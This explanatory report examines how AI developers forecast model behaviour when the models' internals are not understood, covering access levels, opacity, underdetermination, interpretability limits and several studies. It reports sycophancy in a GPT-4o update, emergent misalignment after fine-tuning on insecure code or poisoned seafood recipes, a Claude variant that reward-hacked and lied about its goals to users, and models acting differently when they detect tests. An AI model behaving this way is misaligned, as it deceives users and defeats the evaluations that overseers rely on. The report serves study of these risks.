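# Predicting a decision-maker whose decision process is not understood: what interpretability adds to a forecast

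## What it means to predict a decision-maker without understanding it

Predicting a decision-maker means saying in advance what a person, a court or an AI model will decide. Forecasters often have to do this without knowing how the decision is made. A lawyer cannot observe a judge's thinking, and an AI company cannot follow most of what happens inside its own models, so both rely on the decision-maker's past behavior. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, try to explain how those models reach decisions, but such an explanation may or may not improve forecasts.

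In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most of the evidence was favourable. The offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions, those users seemed to like it. However, a few expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test, and completed the rollout on 25 April. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic: it flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to roll it back on 28 April.

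OpenAI failed to foresee its model's sycophancy partly because it had no pre-release evaluation for it. But it also had no way to work out from the numbers inside the model how the model would treat people after release, even though it had access to all of those numbers, had designed the training, and could run the model as often as it liked. Even its explanation afterwards was tentative. It suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, may have combined to make the model sycophantic.

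### Having the inside and understanding it

A black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. Auditors of AI systems usually define the term by access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access lets someone design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Grey-box access lies in between. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has black-box access, a business that deploys somebody else's model has the logs and prompts but not the weights, and the model's owner has full access.

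*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component. The comparison slightly overstates how much can be learned from a language model's weights, because they are billions of unlabelled numbers, unlike car parts, which have names and known functions.

An observer can be in one of three situations, though the access terms distinguish only two. The observer may have no access to the system's internals, or may have access without understanding, as OpenAI did in April 2025. In the third situation, the observer has a mechanistic account, which describes the internal steps by which the system turns an input into a decision. Understanding can also be partial, since researchers can have a decent account of one behaviour and none of another. Barez, Wu and colleagues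 (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that developers still build ever more powerful systems without fully understanding how they work or what they will do in unfamiliar situations.

### What goes on inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and the model then gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random draw, called sampling, makes the model's "decision" a matter of chance. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.97 as the first word of its reply and "Sure" 0.03. A tester who asks once will most likely see a refusal, but one who asks a hundred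 times should expect about three replies that start with "Sure".

Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally for each new input, using weights that stay the same from one request to the next. In a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, which then transform the numbers at each position separately. For each token, an attention head calculates how much to draw from each token available to it, then brings over a mixture of their information in those proportions. In "Mary thanked John because she", a head might carry something about Mary to the position of "she".

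Both kinds of parts add their results to a running total, which Barez and colleagues describe as a shared channel:

activations after a layer = activations before it + what the attention heads added + what the perceptron block added

Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask what each part contributed to it. They can also use ablation, which means disabling one part and seeing how the output changes.

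### Opacity

A decision process is opaque to an observer who cannot see or cannot follow its steps. The philosopher of science Humphreys (2008) gave a strict definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time exactly when at least one "epistemically relevant" element of it is unknown to them at that time. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know every such element.

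The definition is relative to a person and a date, so a model can be opaque to a regulator and less so to its developer, or opaque now and clear in ten years. A process counts as opaque to anyone who doesn't know every relevant element of it, which makes nearly every interesting process opaque to nearly everyone. The definition therefore depends heavily on what "relevant" means, and Humphreys says only that this varies with the kind of process. A forecaster would naturally take it to mean "whatever would change the forecast". Someone could then be ignorant of almost everything in a model and still know all they need, provided the things they don't know never affect the decision they are forecasting.

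Humphreys attributed the opacity of computer simulations to computations too fast and too complex for any human to reproduce or understand. Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed doesn't matter, since people can read the logs of a fast computation afterwards. Size is a real obstacle, because checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who had checked every step might not see how the steps together produce the result.

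Creel therefore divides transparency into three kinds:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

One kind of understanding does not guarantee another. Cosmologists knew what function two standard software packages were meant to compute, but only comparing the two exposed coding errors. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm and the code would not reveal this fault, because it is in the hardware.

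Creel points out that an observer with a neural network's weights and an input image could in principle trace every neuron's response and arrive at the network's classification. The observer still would not know why the network classified the image that way, or how much each neuron contributed. A machine-learning system contains two algorithms: the learning algorithm, which engineers wrote, and the one that training produced. Developers know the first well but lack functional transparency about the second.

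### Why running the model is not enough

The tracing gives the right answer. Anyone with the weights can get a model's response to an input by running the model on it. Why forecast the response instead of running the model?

One reason is that nobody can test an input that nobody has thought of. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Tests based on how people used ChatGPT the year before could miss this change. Researchers call inputs like those already tested "in-distribution" and inputs of a different kind "out-of-distribution". This report calls them "familiar" and "unfamiliar".

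A model's decisions also depend on its surroundings. A model that works as an agent calls tools, reads files and searches the web, and what comes back affects its next decision. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Although they worked inside OpenAI and started from real users' words, their largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real one.

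Evaluations can also miss rare behaviours because they use far fewer queries than deployment does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an evaluation typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a billion queries will produce it about 10,000 times.

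And for some decisions, seeing the result is the harm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination. The key question there is whether anybody could have anticipated the failure, and an explanation afterwards does not answer it. (With people the option of trying and seeing hardly exists. No litigant gets to run the judge on tomorrow's case tonight, and then again with a different defendant.)

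Creel concludes that when a system has infinitely many possible inputs, predicting its behaviour requires a model of the system and of how it will treat inputs. This leaves open how detailed the model must be, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses one that maps features of the situation to success or failure without representing any mechanism. Creel also acknowledges that understanding a system can only help prediction so far, because the only way to learn the output of some computations is to carry them out.

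### What there is to predict

"Predicting the model" can mean at least five things, and a method that does well at one of them may be hopeless at another.

The most obvious thing to predict is a single decision, such as whether the model will refuse a particular request. A forecast can also predict a rate, such as the share of replies that contain a deception, but knowing the rate may not help predict a single decision. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that perform equally well on average, at 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog gets thicker, so a simple formula predicts the trips of either quite well. For two of the others, the failures follow a complicated pattern, if any. Because the average is the same for all six, it gives a passenger little help in deciding whether to get in.

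A third target for prediction is the outcome of a decision, as distinct from the decision itself. A company that asks a model for a marketing speech wants to know whether the speech will offend anyone and whether it will sell the product. The company cannot predict the wording and would not want to, since it is paying for something original.

To assess worst-case risk, Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single sampled response to a given input shows a given behaviour. Suppose four queries have elicitation probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.3 for some dangerous behaviour. The average rate is about 8%. The worst-query risk, the highest of the four, is 30%. The share of queries above a threshold of 0.1 is 25%. The aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of the four produces the behaviour if each runs once, is 1 − (1 × 0.99 × 0.98 ×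 0.7), or about 32%. All of these describe the same model on the same queries, and which one a developer needs depends on whether the worry is one catastrophic answer or everyday annoyance.

Finally, one can predict how a change to the input would affect the decision, such as whether the bank's model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned 5,000 more. The altered input is called a counterfactual input. Simulatability is how well one can predict a model's outputs on new inputs, including counterfactual ones.

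### How to score a forecast

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that are correct. If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests, a forecaster who predicts "refuses" every time scores 90% without knowing anything about any particular request. This simple forecast is the baseline that a method must beat to show that it adds something. A method with 92% accuracy makes eight errors where the baseline makes ten, so its accuracy alone overstates how much it adds.

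AUC, short for "area under the curve", suits forecasts that come as scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the behaviour occurred has a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Suppose two replies that turned out harmful had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones had 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless reply, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, but a simple score, such as one based on alarming words in the request, is often a fairer baseline. AUC measures only ranking, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged, even though the first harmful reply would then have a forecast of 9% instead of 90%.

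Correlation can likewise miss large errors. Forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 incidents correlate perfectly with actual counts of 10, 20 and 30, though each is too low by a factor of ten. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates across 60 pairings of a type of misbehaviour with a model release. That is a strong result, but if some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which kinds are common.

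For rare events, the ratio of the larger to the smaller of the forecast and actual rates is a more informative measure of error than the difference between them. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for the model GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The difference is only about a thirtieth of a percentage point, but the actual rate was about 21 times the forecast.

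Their baseline forecast assumed that each type of misbehaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation came closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but it did no better overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance, which measures how improbable a forecast made the counts that then occurred. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. The baseline is very good when rates change little, but it fails when they change a lot, which is when a forecast would be useful.

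Methods that read a model's internals need baselines as much as any other. The most common is the probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A researcher collects activations from, for example, a thousand sentences, labels each sentence for some property, such as whether it is true, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that distinguishes the labels. If the probe then works on new sentences, the activations may contain information about the property, or the probe may just be good at fitting any labels it is given. Barez and colleagues recommend checking this with a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels. A probe that scores 90% on the real property and 85% on the random labels has shown very little, but the same 90% would be worth reporting if the score on random labels were 55%.

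Even when a probe finds information in a model's activations, the model may never use it, since it can be left over from an earlier stage of processing. Researchers usually check by removing what the probe found and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the information probably mattered, but if not, the test is inconclusive because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

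## Why a record of past decisions does not settle the next one

The cheapest forecast assumes that a decision-maker will carry on as before. It needs only a record of past decisions, and it is often right. But the record cannot justify the forecast by itself, for a reason that takes three premises to state:

1. Any finite record of decisions fits many different processes.
2. Those processes lead to different decisions on some inputs outside the record.
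3. Without some knowledge of the process, an observer has no grounds in the record for favouring one of them over another.

If all three are true, the record leaves the decision open whenever the next input is new. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

Suppose a judge has granted bail in all forty of their past cases, and every defendant was a first offender. A judge who grants bail to everyone would produce that record, and so would a judge who grants it only to first offenders. The record therefore can't tell us whether this judge would grant bail to a repeat offender. Another forty cases with first offenders wouldn't help, because both kinds of judge would grant bail in all of them.

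A record of past decisions does not by itself favor either outcome in a new kind of case. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every bail case, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of case, and the judge always decides the same kind in the same way. A rule assigns bail or jail to every kind. If the record covers 100 kinds, 924 remain, so 2^924 rules fit the record. For any uncovered kind, exactly half of those rules lead to bail and half to jail. A forecaster who gave every rule equal weight would put the chance of bail at 50% for each new kind, even for the last one after seeing the other 1,023. To do better, a forecaster has to treat some rules as more likely than others before seeing the record.

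### Green and grue

A record fits many patterns that predict different things, so a forecaster can't settle the next case by continuing the pattern. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call an object "grue" if it is green and was observed before some date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and was not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so each one supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But for an emerald first dug up in 2031, the first generalisation predicts green and the second predicts blue.

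Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition contains a date, since the definition of "green" also contains one if we start from different words. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and were observed before 2030, or are green and were not. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "observed before 2030 and grue, or not so observed and bleen".

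Nobody expects blue emeralds in 2031, and rightly so, but the reasons come from general knowledge of minerals and colours rather than from the list of green stones. A forecaster of AI models often has less background knowledge to use. If a model has refused every dangerous request in a test set, the record fits both "it refuses dangerous requests" and "it refuses dangerous requests of the kinds in this test set".

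### What a clean record does establish

Statistics seems to offer a way round this, because it can put a limit on how often a system fails without identifying the rule behind the failures. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Take 3,000 trials without a failure, and ask which failure rate would produce so clean a record only 5% of the time:

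(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If a decision-maker has no failures in n independent trials with a constant failure rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is roughly 3/n for large n. For 3,000 trials, the bound is about 0.1%, because any true rate above 0.1% would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

Even a failure rate of 0.1%, which the clean record does not rule out, would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. To lower the bound on the failure rate to one in 10 million, a tester would need about 30 million clean trials, unless the trials gave more than pass-or-fail results to extrapolate from.

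The bound also holds only if use resembles the trials. For example, a lock might open with only one of the million possible six-digit codes. A tester who tries 1,000 different codes at random has a 0.1% chance of opening it, so the record will very likely show 1,000 failures. That record is consistent with any of the 999,000 untried codes opening the lock, and also with no code opening it.

Applied to those 1,000 tries, the 3/n formula limits the share of sequences that open the lock to about 0.3%. This is correct, since the true share is one in a million. It is also no protection against a burglar who has the code, because for the burglar the lock opens every time. The failure rate depends on who is typing, and people who want a door open do not type at random. (The same goes for people who attack AI models. They search for an input that works, and then they reuse it.)

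### Moore's machines

The tester of the lock knows that the code has six digits. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine without any such limit on the possibilities. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and the experimenter can give them inputs and watch their outputs but cannot open them. Moore proved that, for any machine and any experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment and different results in some other one.

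MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with a box that has two buttons, 0 and 1, and a light. An experimenter presses the buttons in many different orders for an hour. Button 0 always turns the light off, and button 1 always turns it on. A machine with two states would behave this way, but so would a larger machine that behaves differently only after four presses of button 1 in a row, if the experimenter never tried that sequence. Trying it would rule out that machine, but not one that behaves differently only after five presses.

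An experimenter can identify the box's behaviour completely if they know it has at most n states and can reset it between attempts. Any two such machines that behave differently will do so on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 presses, so it is enough to try every sequence of that length. With five states, that means 2^9 = 512 sequences of nine presses, which would take an afternoon. With fifty states, it means about 6 × 10^29 sequences of 99 presses.

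No amount of button-pressing can reveal the limit, because it is a fact about the inside of the box. A language model is a finite machine of known size, so its developer does have such a limit, but it is far too large to use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible requests of 100 tokens.

### The objection that induction usually works

One objection is that this problem is mainly philosophical, because most processes are regular and one that changes course at an arbitrary date or on the fourth press of a button is a rare oddity. Emeralds remain green, insurers stay in business by predicting from past claims, and a model that refused a request yesterday nearly always refuses it today. OpenAI's figures lend the objection some support. Where rates of misbehaviour barely changed, it was hard to beat the assumption that each kind would stay as common as it had been.

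The objection is right about most forecasts, but it succeeds by rejecting the third premise's supposition that the forecaster knows nothing about the process. A forecaster who relies on the claim that most processes are regular already knows something about this one, if only that it belongs to a class of processes that are mostly regular. However, a forecaster can know that a process is regular in general without knowing whether it is regular in the respect that matters for the next input.

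### When conditions change

A judge's record under an old statute may be a poor guide to their decisions under a new one. The change is obvious, so a sensible lawyer discounts the record. It is harder to know whether to discount it when a change looks too small or too remote to matter.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported such a case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset contained only 6,000 examples, all of which showed a user asking for code and the assistant supplying code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

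The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also changed in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model called for AI to enslave humans and advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave misaligned (here, malicious or deceptive) answers 20% of the time on a small selection of questions and about 6% of the time on a larger set. Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that thousands of samples from the original GPT-4o had contained basically no misaligned answers.

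Those thousands of clean samples were good evidence about the original model, but not about how fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of insecure code would change it. Fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself to cause the change. When the replies to nearly the same requests contained secure code, the misalignment almost vanished. It also mostly vanished when the user asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. Forecasting the effect of the training would have required knowing that the model would respond to the apparent intent behind the code, and its previous answers did not show this.

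Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Evans said on AXRP that "people really did not predict this kind of thing". In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called it "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory or argument that had implied the result. Asking before the announcement was a good precaution, because almost any result looks obvious afterwards. But the survey is modest evidence, since it was small and the people who ran it had made the discovery.

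The researchers who discovered it had not expected it either. They were studying whether models can describe their own habits, and when they asked the insecure-code model to rate its own alignment, it answered 40 out of 100. Betley wondered whether the low score might be accurate and began asking the model open-ended questions. Evans at first suspected that the fine-tuning had broken the model and made its answers random.

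Goodman's problem also arises in Evans's tentative explanation, because the 6,000 training examples are a finite record that fits more than one character. An assistant that is decent in everything except Python would write that code, and so would one that generally means harm. People expected the training to produce the first. Evans suggests that a model trained on human writing gives the second a higher probability, because someone malicious only about code would be very unusual in that writing. If so, the researchers' expectations and the model's earlier training favored different continuations of the same examples.

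Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list several rivals to that explanation in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and conclude that the question is still open. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in what they did wrong, so a forecaster who got the overall rate right might still prepare for the wrong problem. The paper also warns that the usual rates depend on a handful of questions and on which model does the grading, which is a reason not to rely on the 20%.

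Other researchers have found the effect easy to disturb. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in the length of the training responses. When the lengths were evened out, the models could again go back and forth between misaligned and aligned. This does not make the effect unreal, but a forecaster would also have to account for response length, which nobody had thought important.

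In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) most directly challenge the idea that emergent misalignment is unpredictable. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded each model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and measured how far the activations for each of the 822 were from the training prompts' average. Then they fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for "evilness". Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

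The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts. Li and colleagues calculated it on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and used whichever layer gave the best result, though the pattern appears in many layers. A bigger limitation is that their distances depend on the training prompts, which were nearly the same in Betley's secure-code and insecure-code datasets. The distances should therefore be nearly the same for both, yet only the insecure dataset made the model malicious. So the method can predict where misalignment will be worst only if the forecaster already knows that there will be some. Even that requires reading the model's activations, which a record of its answers does not include.

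### When the trigger is rare

If only a rare input triggers a behaviour, predictions from past decisions will be right nearly every time but wrong on the inputs that matter. The lock was an invented example, but ordinary training can produce something similar. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes to test whether a large share of harmless data would prevent broad misalignment. Most of the recipes were harmless, but the 20% that were for fish or seafood each contained a poisonous ingredient.

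The model looked aligned on the standard test. The researchers asked eight general questions, sampled 100 answers to each, and found no misaligned ones. Treated as 800 trials without a failure, these answers put the 95% upper bound on the misalignment rate at about 0.4%. The researchers then asked versions of the same questions that touched on the sea. "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" drew misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, more than twenty times the bound. A question about making quick money in the maritime industry drew them 4.3% of the time, and one about a seafood dinner party 1.4%. The bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the questions in the test, none of which involved the sea. A model that looks aligned on general questions but gives misaligned answers to sea-related ones is about as close to grue as a real system is likely to come.

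The trigger can also be a format. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was instructed to write its answer as a piece of Python text, the rate was 25%. After further training on 10,000 good conversations, models could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code.

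A tester who knows about the fish can easily add the fishing trip to the test, but testers usually don't know what was odd about the training data. Still, Evans argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that when misalignment arises by accident, very extensive and varied testing may turn up slightly worse behaviour somewhere, which testers can then follow up. That seems reasonable for a trigger as broad as the sea, which overlaps with topics such as boats, holidays and dinner. It would not help with the lock, where a code with five correct digits gets the same response as one with none. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some hidden behaviour can be infeasible to detect when someone plants the trigger on purpose.

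### When the decision-maker recognises the test

A restaurant that recognises the health inspector can pass every inspection and still have a filthy kitchen the rest of the time. Even daily inspections for a year wouldn't reveal this, because each one shows only how the kitchen looks during an inspection. The same is true of an AI model that can tell a test from real use and acts differently in the two. If the model passes 3,000 trials but recognises every one as a test, the results bound its failure rate only for situations it recognises as tests.

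This case weakens the objection more than the other two. New data can correct a forecast after conditions change, and a tester might find a rare trigger by chance. But if the behaviour depends on whether anyone is testing, more tests of the same kind only add to the misleading record. Goodman's definition of grue depends on whether someone has observed the object. That seemed the most artificial thing about it, but the distinction is natural for a decision-maker that acts differently depending on who is watching.

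Evans described one relevant experiment to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on coding tasks, some of which allowed it to cheat, and as it learned to cheat it developed other bad behaviour. When a user asked about its goals, the model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, and that humans would not like this. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The model was adapting its answer to the person asking, which it could do without suspecting a test. But anyone testing the model on its final answers alone would have counted these as passes.

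The private reasoning gave the model away, and Evans thinks reading it is a useful check on current models, which are not very strategic about what they write down. He also pointed out that they are inconsistent about this and are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. The other obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real use, and developers do try to measure how often a model suspects it is being tested. But a tester cannot tell from good behaviour alone whether the model mistook the test for real use.

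## How knowing the mechanism could help, and where explanation and prediction part

If we knew what produced a model's good behaviour in a test, we might be able to tell whether that behaviour would continue outside the test. If we knew that the judge who granted bail forty times looks only at whether the defendant has a criminal record, we could forecast the decision on the first defendant who has one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls this the unique value of interpretability. Someone who can see how a model works can in principle deduce what it might do in a situation that nobody can test directly. He compares the model to a clockwork watch that ticks normally today but has a weak part that will break next month.

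This hope rests on four premises:

1. An internal process produces the behaviour.
2. The same process will run on new inputs, or the forecaster knows what switches the system to a different one.
3. The forecaster can identify the process from the inputs at hand.
4. The forecaster can work out what the process will do without running every case.

If all four are true, someone who knows the mechanism can forecast behavior even for inputs unlike anything in the record. They are true of the watch, because its gears move the hands, the same gears will turn next month, a watchmaker can see them, and the watchmaker knows what a worn tooth leads to. For a language model, each is open to dispute.

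### Whether there is a process to find

Arithmetic on a model's weights and activations produces every output, but it helps a forecaster little unless someone can reduce it to a much shorter description. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can. They say it is only an assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific processes a human could grasp. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph. If someone could, the model might not have needed to be so large. They also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

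Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand.

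The argument from size is also weaker against forecasting than against complete understanding. Predicting whether a model will refuse a certain kind of request does not require explaining how it handles French grammar. Hinton's point is harder to answer, because even some single behaviours, such as recognising pedestrians, may have no short description.

### Whether the same process will run next time

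A correct account of how a model handles current inputs may not apply to future ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did the job less well, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott think this problem is general, because a short description of a model leaves out edge cases, which are often where the danger is.

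Networks also contain spare mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a "hydra effect", in which a behaviour survives the ablation of the components that seemed to cause it. Similarly, the mains supply explains why a hospital's lights are on today, but someone who didn't know about the backup generator would wrongly forecast darkness in a power cut.

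The premise allows for this, since it requires only that the forecaster know what switches the system from one process to another. Someone who knows about the generator and what starts it can forecast what will happen in the power cut better than someone who has watched the lit windows for a year. Leo Gao argues similarly in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025) that people who understand why a safety method works can better judge which changes might break it, while people who got their software to run by toggling settings don't know when it will stop working.

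The forecaster has to find a hidden mechanism before the conditions that activate it arise. A commenter on Gao's essay objected that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it would invalidate the answer. For a large network, that is nearly as hard as understanding all of it.

### Whether the inputs at hand can identify it

Goodman's problem also applies inside the model, because a finite set of activations can fit more than one account. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough for them to check a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is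 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out a behaviour by themselves. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they then looked for every interpretation of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They tested each match by altering the neurons' activations and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

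None of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

A forecaster could still use any of the 85 circuits to predict the network's output. Apart from a little random noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and every circuit gives the right answer to each. The explanations differ on what happens inside the network, which matters to someone who wants to repair it. The paper discusses the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the system. It notes that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions.

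A rule that fits every tested input can still fail on others, and with a language model, the tested inputs are always only some of the possible ones. Suppose researchers studied the XOR network without ever giving it two 1s. The rule "output 1 if either input is 1" would fit the other three inputs as well as XOR does, but it would predict 1 for two 1s, and the network outputs 0.

An explanation can even seem to fit a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The AI version uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple probe of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews could still tell positive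 from negative better than chance. The paper recommends running each method on a randomised copy of the network as a comparison, though it calls this a very low bar.

Language models, however, might leave less room for rival explanations than toy networks do. When the researchers trained one small network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to do far more than four things. The researchers accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but say that someone would have to show why. Rival explanations are also useful whenever they disagree about a particular input, because a tester can run that input and see which is right. For the model trained on poisonous seafood recipes, an explanation that mentioned the sea would have been useful even as one of several candidates, because it would have led the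 testers to ask about a fishing trip.

### Langton's ant

Someone can know a process completely and still be unable to predict what it will do. In 1986 the computer scientist Chris Langton described an imaginary ant on an endless grid of white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then switches the square's colour and moves forward one square.

For a few hundred steps the ant makes small, often symmetrical patterns. It then wanders in apparent disorder until, after about 10,000 steps, it falls into a cycle of 104 steps that moves it diagonally away forever. Nothing in the rules suggests this. Although people knew the whole process, which never changed and had no rival account, they discovered this behavior by running the ant.

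Some questions about the ant do have answers that follow from the rules alone. For example, it can never stay inside a finite region:

- Suppose it did. It would then keep returning to certain squares, and eventually visit no others. Take the top row of those squares, and the rightmost square in that row.
- The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. Returning to a square always takes an even number of moves, so the ant always enters a given square in the same way, either horizontally or vertically.
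- If it enters our corner square horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn. But the square has changed colour by the next visit, so the ant must then turn left and go up, to a square it was supposed never to visit again. If it enters vertically, the same contradiction arises on the right-hand side.

Whether a forecaster can work out the consequences of a known process depends on the question. A short argument from the rules of Langton's ant settles whether it will ever stay within some area, and the argument covers infinitely many steps without running any of them. The ant's diagonal path, however, took 10,000 steps to appear. Nobody can tell in advance whether "will this model ever deceive its user?" has a similarly short answer or can only be answered by running the model.

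A coarser description sometimes makes a shortcut possible. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere. They recommend studying AI models in the same way, through patterns of activity across many neurons. They still propose looking inside the model, but they object to starting from its smallest parts.

### Prediction without explanation

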